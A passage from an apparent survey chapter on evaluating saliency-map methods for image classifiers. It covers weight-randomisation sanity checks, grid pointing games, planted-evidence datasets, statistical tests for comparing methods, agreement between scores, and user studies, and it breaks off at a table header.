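ImageNet and VOC photographs come with labels and boxes, but not with a record of which pixels a particular network used. Domeniconi and colleagues argue that real photographs have no correct map in general, because the answer depends on the network and the shortcuts it has learned. Researchers can still construct cases in which part of the answer is known. They can overwrite the network's learned weights and see whether the map changes, or join several photographs and compute the map for a class that appears in only one of them. They can also insert evidence into the images and train a network that has to use it.

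### Replacing the weights with random values

An edge detector traces the outline of a bird without using a classifier at all, and its output looks much like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether a method's maps depend on the network's weights. Their ImageNet experiment used a network called Inception v3:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
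2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next block of layers, and continue down until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the map is to the original one.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the network's learned weights were replaced with random ones. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed much the same even when every weight was random, so they don't help show what a network has learned.

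The results for gradient × input and integrated gradients depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the map values. After several blocks were randomized, the bird was still visible and the maps' absolute values were still correlated with those of the originals. With the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports a similar result for VGG-19. Gradient × input still showed the bird whichever single layer was randomized, but the bird disappeared from the maps made by the paper's own variant when any layer was randomized.

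Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. By structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which makes any two of them similar.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. They used only small images of digits and clothing. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit, even though the network had memorised random labels.

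### Criticisms of the randomisation test

A method can fail a randomisation test because of the photographs used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that an ImageNet photograph usually shows one object near the middle. A random network may respond to that object simply because it stands out, so a correct map could look the same before and after randomisation.

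They built a task without this problem from small ImageNet photographs. Each image combined a photograph from one group of five classes, such as "espresso", with one from another group, such as "baboon", and the label always came from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a ResNet-18 with random weights, but only the espresso for one trained on the task, so it passed this time.

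This result leaves some doubt about guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps rather than scores. Their network could also learn to ignore the second group whatever the target class, so a method could pass without producing different maps for different classes. Rebuffi and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation's maps are almost identical for the most and least probable classes.

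Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that noise gets excellent scores. One factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and $C_2$ is 0.0009. If the covariance is 0.03, the factor is 0.75. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is 0.01, which counts as a clear pass. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so the gradient's good result may partly reflect its speckle.

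Randomising the upper layers also changes the network less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map leaves it blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If two equally large groups of neurons get new random weights and one group is ten times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weaker group will outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one only about 3% of the time.

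The effect is especially strong in ResNets, whose skip connections copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed, which seems right because the network's outputs were still similar.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a form of deletion, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred patches. On deletion, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, roughly the reverse of the randomisation results. Deletion is itself biased towards maps of certain shapes, but the disagreement supports their advice to use randomisation as a yes-or-no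 check and not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops them further. Smooth MPRT reduces the influence of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT measures how much more complex a map becomes once the whole network is random, instead of comparing maps. A map that is noise from the start has little room to become more complex, so noise alone should no longer score well. Neither fix can show that a map marks the right pixels.

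Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed when the experimenters randomised the network, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. The test can't establish this, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass.

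The randomisation test is easy to add to an ImageNet or VOC comparison because it needs only the network and about 1,000 of the images already in use. Researchers should report the similarity between maps with and without their signs, and how much the class scores changed. An edge detector makes a good control because it ought to fail. Computing each map twice on the unchanged network also helps. If two runs of RISE differ because it used too few masks, a low similarity after randomisation doesn't show that the map depends on the weights.

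### Grids of photographs

The grid pointing game keeps the trained weights and changes the image. Rao and colleagues, who used it in their comparison of layers, took it from 2021 work by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele. The image is a grid of four ImageNet photographs of different classes, 448 by 448 pixels in all, and the score is the share of the map's positive total that falls in the target class's cell. With $A^+(p)$ for the positive value at pixel $p$,

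$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in \text{cell } j} A^+(p)}$$

Suppose the target is in the top-left cell, and a gradient × input map has these totals:

| Cell | Positive values | Negative values | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (target) | 45 | −15 | 30 |
| Top right | 30 | −25 | 5 |
| Bottom left | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The score is 45/(45 + 30 + 15 + 10) = 0.45. A uniform map would score 0.25, so this map is better than chance, but more than half of its positive total is still on the wrong photographs.

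Blurring the map enough for the positive and negative values within each cell to cancel, without spilling into the next cell, leaves only the net values and raises the score to 30/35 = 0.86. Rao and colleagues can reasonably defend this kind of blurring because, in the networks they tested, the gradient × input values add up to the class score, apart from constant terms. Summing neighbouring values therefore estimates what a whole region contributed.

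Blurring real maps can change how the methods rank. On VGG-19, blurring raised the score of integrated gradients at the input pixels from near chance to above that of Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. The two methods also tended more to succeed and fail on the same grids. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels raised the rank correlation between their scores from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG-19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152.

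Blurring doesn't systematically help gradient × input on networks with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the recentring, which makes the signs of individual contributions close to arbitrary, so there is little meaning in blurring's cancellation of positive values against negative ones.

### Separate classification heads

A map can mark the wrong cell and still accurately show what the network used. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may use the fur in one photograph as evidence for the breed in the other. Using only confidently classified photographs makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

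DiFull, Rao and colleagues' stricter version of the test, passes each of the four photographs in the grid through the convolutional layers separately. Each photograph also has its own classification head, the final layers that turn feature maps into class scores. The other three photographs have no connection to that head, so any value the map places on them is an error. The bottom-right photograph has the same class as the top-left one, which exposes methods that mark anything resembling the target class.

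The table summarises how the methods did on the two tests. "Last layer" means the last convolutional layer.

| Method | Ordinary grid, input pixels | Ordinary grid, last layer | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | near chance | good | near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | poor | good | marks both photographs of the class |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | good | good | near perfect |
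| Occlusion (sliding window) | uneven | good | near perfect at the input pixels |
| RISE | poor | poor | poor |

Grad-CAM's error comes from the same averaging step that hurts it at early layers. If a feature map responds to both dogs, both light up, although only the top-left dog can affect the class score. If they light up equally and nothing else does, Grad-CAM scores 0.5 on the test. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM also use one weight per feature map and have the same problem, while LayerCAM avoids it.

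RISE does badly because its masks are random. A pixel in a disconnected photograph gets credit whenever a mask leaves both it and the target visible. With 1,000 masks, these coincidences don't average out.

Gradient methods can hardly fail this test, because a disconnected photograph has a gradient of zero, however poor the map is elsewhere. Even the plain gradient scores nearly perfectly, though it can't distinguish the four cells on the ordinary grid at the input.

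Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't have this guarantee. Rao and colleagues inserted a layer with two extra neurons that add up the activations of the disconnected photographs with opposite signs. The two cancel, so the network's output doesn't change. But the version of the method that did best on the grids follows only positive contributions, and it moved nearly all of the map to the disconnected photographs. Its good scores therefore depend on how the network is implemented as well as on what it computes.

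A high score on the ordinary grid shows that a method can find the photograph that belongs to the target class. A high score with separate heads shows that the method does not mark places that cannot affect the output. Neither version tests where the map falls within the correct cell, so a map that covers the dog gets the same score as one that covers only the carpet. Rao and colleagues describe the separate-heads test as necessary but not sufficient.

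Both versions suit ILSVRC2012 because they need labels but no bounding boxes. *How to Probe* (2025), which studies how to get better explanations from existing methods, uses two-by-two ImageNet grids alongside the energy-based pointing game and pixel deletion. These tests combine well because the other two cover the part of the map that the grid score leaves out.

On VOC, the target class must appear in only one of the four photographs. Random selection would often break this rule for "person", which appears in about two-fifths of the validation images. A comparison on either dataset should score every method at the same layer, with and without the same blur, and list a uniform map's score of 0.25 in the table.

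### Pasted objects and rendered birds

Planted evidence can show whether a map marks something that a network has learned to ignore. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced a dataset called BAM for this purpose. They cut objects of ten classes out of COCO photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, so that every object appears in every scene. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images. Removing one part of the image confirms what each network uses:

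| Test images | Object network's accuracy | Scene network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. A pasted dog is therefore essential to the object network but useless to the scene network, so a good saliency method should mark it much more strongly for the object network.

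Yang and Kim's model contrast score is the map's average value on the object for the object network minus its average value there for the scene network. If a method's maps average 0.6 on the dog for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network, the method scores 0.4. An edge detector scores 0 because its map is the same for both networks. A map of all zeros also scores 0, although it would pass a test that checked only whether the scene network's map has low values on the dog.

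There are two other scores. One is the percentage of images in which the scene network's map gives the dog less weight than the scenery the dog covers. The other is how often the map hardly changes when a dog-like patch is added to the image, after an optimiser has adjusted the patch so that it hardly changes the network's output.

Yang and Kim found that some methods are more likely than others to mark unimportant objects, and that the three scores rank the methods differently. Passing any one of these tests rules out one kind of false alarm, but it doesn't show that the map marks everything the network used, because the scores don't penalise missed evidence.

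In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because they control the whole image, they can render the same bird again without its beak and measure how far the class score drops. The training set includes birds with missing parts, which avoids the main objection to deletion on photographs, that the network has never seen such images before.

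One of the scores used by Hesse and colleagues compares these drops with how much of the map falls on each part. Others check whether the parts the map marks are enough to keep the prediction, and whether removing them changes it. They applied the scores to 24 combinations of network and explanation method and found different strengths and weaknesses, so a single overall number hides these differences.

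Even in this controlled setting, the right answer is an approximation. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, removing either may barely change the class score, although the network uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring one part at a time assumes the network treats the parts separately.

Domeniconi and colleagues use a simpler dataset, with circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures. The test backgrounds differ from the training backgrounds, so the network can't learn to associate a shape with a scene. They treat the whole shape as the correct map. But one corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle, and a faithful map of a network that relies on that corner would mark only the corner.

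All three datasets remove the link between object and background that makes ImageNet and VOC maps hard to judge. The rendered birds have random backgrounds, so no background goes with a class the way a meadow goes with a cow. Hesse and colleagues also tried real background images and textured parts, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This suggests that visual clutter has little effect on the results, but it is little evidence about backgrounds that help the network recognise the class. A method's rank on rendered birds may therefore not carry over to an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

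Researchers can make tests with planted evidence more like ImageNet by retraining an ImageNet network with a marker added to the images of one class, as Schinagl and colleagues did with white circles on photographs of sunglasses. To score a method, they would first check that the network relies on the marker by confirming that its confidence falls when the marker is removed. They could then compare how much of each map falls on the marker for the retrained and original networks, as in Yang and Kim's contrast score. The same procedure works for VOC, where researchers retrain the network anyway. A method that passes can reveal a small, visible shortcut, but it may still miss one spread over the whole image, such as a colour cast.

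### Distracting regions in real ImageNet photographs

The newest of these tests, *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), looks for parts of real ImageNet photographs that distract a classifier, rather than pasting anything into the image. It starts from Salient ImageNet, a collection that links each class to visual features and marks where they occur. Five crowd workers judged each feature, and the experiment keeps only the features that most of the workers placed outside the main object.

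The next step is to search for marked regions whose effect on the class score reverses sign. To avoid relying on one set of outlines, the procedure locates each region again from the workers' written descriptions, keeps the regions where the two outlines agree well enough, and measures their effect a second time. The test uses a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16). It divides each photograph into 49 patches and fills the hidden ones with the average ImageNet colour.

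This design keeps the natural link between objects and their surroundings, but the experimenters now have to measure the right answer instead of building it in. This measurement depends on the fill value, and the half-hidden photographs are unfamiliar to the network, as in deletion. The photographs also come from ImageNet's training set, and a network may respond differently to surroundings it saw in training than to new ones. Repeating the search on validation images, with a second fill value, would show how many of the distracting regions remain.

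## Deciding whether one method is better than another

In the VOC pointing game with ResNet-50, c-MWP scored 90.7% and Grad-CAM scored 90.4%. These scores are so close that their order could easily change with another set of test photographs.

### Sampling error

If a method has probability $p$ of scoring a hit in each of $n$ independent trials, its hit rate has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

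A hit rate of 90% over 4,952 trials, one per VOC test image, has a standard error of 0.43 points. If two methods each had their own sample of images, the difference between their hit rates would have a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.60 points. c-MWP's lead over Grad-CAM is only half of that, so by this rough measure we can't tell which method is better.

The real test has one trial for every class present in an image, or about 7,000 trials, which would lower the standard error to 0.36 points. But the published score is the mean of 20 class accuracies, and its standard error is

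$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{20}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{20}\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}$$

Suppose one class has 2,000 trials, nine have 400 each and ten have 130 each, and the method is right 90% of the time in every class. Pooling the 6,900 trials gives a standard error of 0.36 points, while averaging the accuracies of the classes gives 0.47. The average has the larger standard error because each of the ten rare classes, with a standard error of 2.6 points, counts as much as the class with 2,000 trials.

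Some gaps in the table are large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain them. c-MWP leads extremal perturbations by 1.8 points, which is 2.7 times the standard error of a difference in this example.

### Paired tests

These calculations treat the methods as if each had its own photographs. In fact, Fong and colleagues ran every method on the same ones, and many trials are easy for both methods or hard for both. Only the trials in which one method hits and the other misses can tell them apart. McNemar's test uses just these trials. If c-MWP alone hits in $b$ trials and Grad-CAM alone hits in $c$ trials, then

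$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A $z$ beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely if the methods are equally accurate. A gap of 0.3 points over 7,000 trials means $b - c = 21$. If $b$ is 221 and $c$ is 200, $z$ is 1.0 and the gap could well be chance. If $b$ is 31 and $c$ is 10, $z$ is 3.3 and chance is a poor explanation. The published accuracies are consistent with both cases, but publishing the hits and misses for each image could settle such questions.

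McNemar's test compares pooled accuracies, not class averages, and it assumes independent trials, although a horse and its rider in one photograph are hardly independent. The bootstrap avoids both problems:

1. Draw 4,952 images at random from the test set, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both methods' class-averaged accuracies on these images and take the difference.
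3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If it includes zero, the images don't show which method is better.

For average drop or the deletion score, one can subtract one method's score from the other's on each image, then compute the mean difference and its standard error. This pairing helps because the classifier's confidence drops easily on some images whichever map guides the removal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used a form of deletion and found average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 between different methods' scores on the same images. With a correlation of 0.6, pairing shrinks the standard error by 37%, as much as using 2.5 times as many images would.

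Tables that compare many methods need a stricter significance threshold. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so at the usual 5% level, one or two pairs would appear to differ even if all the methods were equally good.

With 50,000 ImageNet images, nearly every difference between methods is statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for sampling error. Two published values of Grad-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 differ by 20 points, about 90 times the largest possible standard error for a sample of that size, so the difference must come from the experimental set-up.

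### Rankings on different networks

To compare two rankings of the same methods, researchers usually compute Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ methods and $d$ for the difference between a method's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows it for the ADCC scores that Poppi and colleagues report for four CAM methods on two networks.

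| Method | ADCC, VGG-16 | Rank | ADCC, ResNeXt-50 | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 81.66 | 1 | 75.38 | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 75.65 | 2 | 73.16 | 4 | 4 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 71.72 | 3 | 73.58 | 3 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 53.52 | 4 | 76.09 | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/60 = -0.4$. Grad-CAM moves from last place to first. A correlation based on four methods is weak evidence by itself, because there are only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. The size of the gaps also matters. The four scores span 28 points on VGG-16 but only 3 on ResNeXt-50.

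Grad-CAM moves up the ranking under ADCC because its maps are smaller, which raises its ADCC score. It ranks last of the four methods on average drop, insertion and deletion for all six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested.

Average drop ranks the four methods in the same order on five of the six networks and swaps only two of them on the sixth. But it also ranks the meaningless Fake-CAM map first every time, so a ranking can be consistent across networks and still be wrong.

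The published tables allow the same calculation for other changes of network, dataset and score:

| Source | Score | What changes | Methods | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues | Pointing game, VOC | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 8 | 0.76 |
| Fong and colleagues | Pointing game, VGG-16 | VOC to COCO | 8 | 0.90 |
| Fong and colleagues | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | VOC to COCO | 8 | 1.00 |
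| Schinagl and colleagues | Insertion minus deletion | ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/32 | 9 | 0.83 |
| Schinagl and colleagues | Average drop | ViT-B/16 to ViT-B/32 | 9 | 0.98 |

In the pointing game, changing the dataset affects the ranking of methods less than changing the network does. The rankings on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have a correlation of 0.76, and the same four methods lead on both, but among those four the correlation is −0.8. A pointing game result on VGG-16 is therefore useful for ruling out weak methods on ResNet-50, but not for choosing among the best.

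The transformer results have a similar split. In the experiments by Schinagl and colleagues, TIS, AHA, MDA and a method based on bidirectional attention take the first four places on insertion minus deletion with both transformers, and Grad-CAM comes last. The order of the four methods in between changes, with Transition Attention falling from fifth to eighth when the patch size increases from 16 to 32 pixels.

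Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, tests 17 saliency methods with 20 scores on images, 3D scans and point clouds. For images, it uses ImageNet, retina scans and aerial photographs, each with ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 (another convolutional network) and DeiT (a vision transformer). They found that rankings usually carry over from one dataset or network to another within the same kind of data.

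They report two exceptions. The CAM methods change rank more than others when the network changes, perhaps because the last layers of different networks represent different things. Layer-wise relevance propagation ranks differently on transformers than on convolutional networks, partly because transformers require different propagation rules. Rao and colleagues, who tested only convolutional networks, also found this method sensitive to the architecture, while the other methods behaved similarly across networks.

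The exception for CAM methods matters because they fill most of the tables for ILSVRC2012 and VOC. Grad-CAM is among the leaders in the pointing game with ResNet-50. Of the nine methods that Schinagl and colleagues tested with ViT-B/16, however, it ranks last on average drop (84%), insertion and deletion. Anyone choosing a method for a transformer should therefore look for results on transformers.

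### Whether the scores agree

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it should. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. The saliency methods were the gradient, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the prediction among the pixels.

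One of the scores measures how far confidence falls as the 100 most important pixels are removed one by one. Another measures the fall when the least important pixels are removed first, so a small fall is good. The two scores gave roughly opposite rankings. Gradient × input was the best method on the first score and the worst on the second, where the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. These results came from replacing removed pixels with the average colour. With random colours, SHAP replaced gradient × input at the top of the first ranking.

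The second score favours edge detectors because they give low values to flat patches of colour, and painting over part of a flat patch with the average colour removes little information.

To measure consistency from image to image, Tomsett and colleagues ranked the five maps separately for each image and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. The highest value was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often require. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images and so made the rankings look more consistent.

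The 0.65 threshold is very demanding for this purpose. With only two methods and many images, alpha equals $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the better method wins. An alpha of 0.48 means the better method wins on 85% of the images, and 0.65 means it wins on 90%. A method that wins on 55% of 10,000 images is clearly better on average, but alpha would be only 0.01. Low values are therefore a good reason not to assume that the best method on average gives the best map for a particular photograph, but they don't show that the average ranking would change with new images.

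Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores across images for each method. For SHAP, the fall in confidence from removing the most important pixels first had a correlation of 0.77 with the fall from removing the least important first. Since a large fall is good in the first case and bad in the second, SHAP tended to do well by one score on the images where it did badly by the other. Both scores probably depend heavily on how easily the network's confidence falls for a given photograph, regardless of the saliency map.

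Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network on one dataset, and they present the result as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) tries to raise alpha by changing how the network is trained. This may make benchmarks steadier, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing network.

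Klein and colleagues tested agreement on a larger scale. For each method, they tested whether its ranks on different scores were closer together than random ranks would be, at a 10% significance level. The scores agreed in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients (a version of integrated gradients that averages over many starting images). For occlusion, gradient × input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, they agreed in only about 27% of cases, compared with the roughly 10% expected by chance.

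The disagreement can be extreme, as it is for LRP Attention, a method for transformers. Of the 11 faithfulness scores on images, three (including ROAD) rank it first, and three others rank it 16th or 17th out of 17. Its ranks have a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with 4.9 for ranks drawn at random.

LATEC computes each score on only 50 images per dataset. A 90% hit rate over 50 images would have a standard error of 4.2 points, so some of the disagreement may be noise. LATEC also ran some methods with poor settings. LIME had to estimate the importance of 196 squares from 10 masked images, which is far too few. It ranked 16th or 17th on seven of the 11 faithfulness scores, although Petsiuk and colleagues had found it better than Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion. The scores may agree on LIME only because its settings were bad.

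The three complexity scores in LATEC, which are better when a map concentrates its values on few pixels, agree almost perfectly. Klein and colleagues still distrust them because the scores treat each pixel separately. A few scattered dots therefore count as simpler than one compact blob, even though most people would probably find the blob easier to read.

Schinagl and colleagues (2026) used the full ImageNet validation set, which avoids the problem of small samples. They were testing their own method, not the scores, but their tables show how far the scores agree. The rank correlation between insertion minus deletion and average drop is 0.38 on both transformers. With nine methods, it would have to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. On ViT-B/16, MDA ranks third by insertion minus deletion and eighth by average drop, while ViT-CX ranks seventh and second. Switching between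 these two scores changes the order much more than switching between the two transformers.

Two other scores in the same table agree perfectly. One is insertion minus deletion, and the other compares the network's accuracy, rather than its confidence, when the most and the least important regions are removed. The two are so similar that the second adds almost no independent evidence.

### What to do when scores disagree

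Poppi and colleagues combine several measurements into one score because separate scores make comparisons cumbersome. The best argument for a combined score is that it fixes the trade-offs in advance, so an author can't choose the most flattering measurement after seeing the results. It also helps an engineer who must choose one method to install.

The weakness is that the formula fixes how much each measure counts, and readers may have different priorities. Grad-CAM has the best ADCC on ResNeXt-50 but ranks last on the three faithfulness scores. Averaging many scores also counts the same evidence twice when some of them are near-duplicates. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) computes the correlations between scores to find such duplicates, which is a sensible step before averaging.

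Klein and colleagues prefer to compare methods by a profile, which gives the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks across the scores, alongside the individual results, so that disagreement between scores stays visible. Judged by its mean rank of 7.5 alone, LRP Attention would seem slightly better than average, but its profile shows that it does very well on some scores and very badly on others. Tomsett and colleagues likewise advise developers to use several scores and to investigate why they differ.

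However, ranks don't show the size of the gaps. In the pointing game with ResNet-50, c-MWP leads Grad-CAM by 0.3 points and plain Excitation Backprop leads guided backpropagation by 7.2, but both leads count as one rank. A profile should therefore include the scores themselves, with confidence intervals. Authors can also emphasise whichever column of the profile suits them, unless they name their main score before running the experiment.

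The third response is to choose the score by the intended use. Bodria and colleagues describe three kinds of evaluation along these lines: formal scores that need no people, tests with experts on a real task, and simplified tasks for people without expertise. The argument for this approach is that many disagreements between scores are not errors. MWP beats c-MWP at drawing boxes and loses to it at pointing because the two tests measure different things. A user can choose planted markers to find shortcuts, or boxes to get rough object outlines. The difficulty is showing that a score predicts success at the intended task, since a plausible description of the task is not enough to establish this.

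The best starting point is the intended use, because without one there is no basis for weighting a combined score or interpreting a profile. The other scores can then serve as checks. On ResNeXt-50, for example, someone who wants to direct attention to a small region might choose Grad-CAM over Score-CAM, because its maps average 26% of full brightness, compared with 47% for Score-CAM. However, Grad-CAM's maps lose 28% of the network's confidence, while Score-CAM's lose 7%.

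## Testing whether the maps help people

To find out whether a score predicts success at a real task, researchers can test the maps on people. Some studies ask participants which of two maps they prefer, but this doesn't measure usefulness. Others do measure it, by testing whether people perform a task, such as spotting the network's mistakes, better with a map than without one.

### Which map people prefer

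Chattopadhyay and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM++ with a preference study as well as automatic scores. They chose the five ImageNet classes on which VGG-16 had the highest F1 scores, all above 0.94. F1 is high only if the network finds most images of a class and rarely gives that label to other images. They used the 50 validation images from each class, 250 in total. Thirteen people who knew nothing about deep learning saw each image with its class name and two maps, without being told which method made each map. They picked the map that better described the object, or answered "same". Each image had one point, divided in proportion to the votes, so a map with 5 of the 13 votes received 0.38.

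Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ inspires more trust in the network. The scores correspond to 3,250 votes, but only 13 people cast them, so the votes are much weaker evidence than 3,250 independent opinions would be.

The bigger problem is that participants were asked which map best describes the object. This tests localisation by eye, and Grad-CAM++ maps tend to cover more of the object. Participants could not know what VGG-16 had used, so they could easily prefer an unfaithful map, as with the cow in the meadow. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses the term confirmation bias for viewers accepting a map because it marks what they would have used themselves. The network also made very few mistakes on the chosen classes, and people need explanations most when the network is wrong.

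People may also overestimate how much explanations help them. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Participants also rated how well they understood the explanations, on a scale where 3 is fair and 4 is good. Their average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they saw how they had done on the tasks.

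### Spotting the network's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to decide whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Each participant judged 30 test images, each shown with the network's label and confidence. Half of the participants judged ImageNet photographs and the other half judged dog breeds. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest had adversarial perturbations that made the network misclassify them.

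On each dataset, one group saw only the classifier's label and confidence. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third also saw an extremal perturbation map. A fourth saw the output of a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks whatever stands out in a picture. Its output contains no information about the classifier. The fifth group saw the image's "nearest neighbours", the three training photographs of the predicted class most similar to it according to the classifier's features.

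On ImageNet, people were right 72.4% of the time with the confidence alone, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with extremal perturbations, 72.1% with the salient-object detector and 76.1% with the nearest neighbours. Each group had just over 30 people, and individual accuracies had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Grad-CAM and no map therefore extends about 4 points either side of zero, so Grad-CAM could have modestly helped or harmed accuracy.

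The results are more informative when split by whether the label was right. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on photographs without adversarial alterations.

| Aid | ImageNet, right label | ImageNet, wrong label | Dogs, right label | Dogs, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6 | 60.8 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Extremal perturbations | 86.7 | 60.3 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
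| Salient-object detector (control) | 83.8 | 60.4 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3 | 63.3 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

With either kind of saliency map, participants accepted more of the right labels and also more of the wrong ones. The effect was largest for extremal perturbations on dogs, where participants caught fewer than a third of the network's mistakes. Across all dog images, including adversarial ones, they did significantly worse with these maps than with the confidence alone (56.7% against 61.7%).

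Accepting labels more readily can still help people. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate people would be on the ordinary mix of ImageNet photographs, most of which the network classifies correctly. A rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence would be right 80.8% of the time. People shown only the confidence would reach 84.8%, and people shown Grad-CAM would reach 88.8%. But all three kinds of heatmap, including the control that ignores the classifier, improved on the fixed rule by about 6 to 8 points, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on explaining the network.

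Eleven machine learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time. With so few people, this gap could be due to chance. No expert group worked without an aid for comparison.

Kim and colleagues made the task harder to pass by simply agreeing. They recruited 950 people for 19 studies of 50 each, covering two heatmap methods and two methods that compare parts of an image with stored examples. In their "distinction" task, participants saw one photograph with four maps, each for a different class, and picked the map for the correct class. They didn't see the class names because the names would have given away the answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

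| Grad-CAM | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
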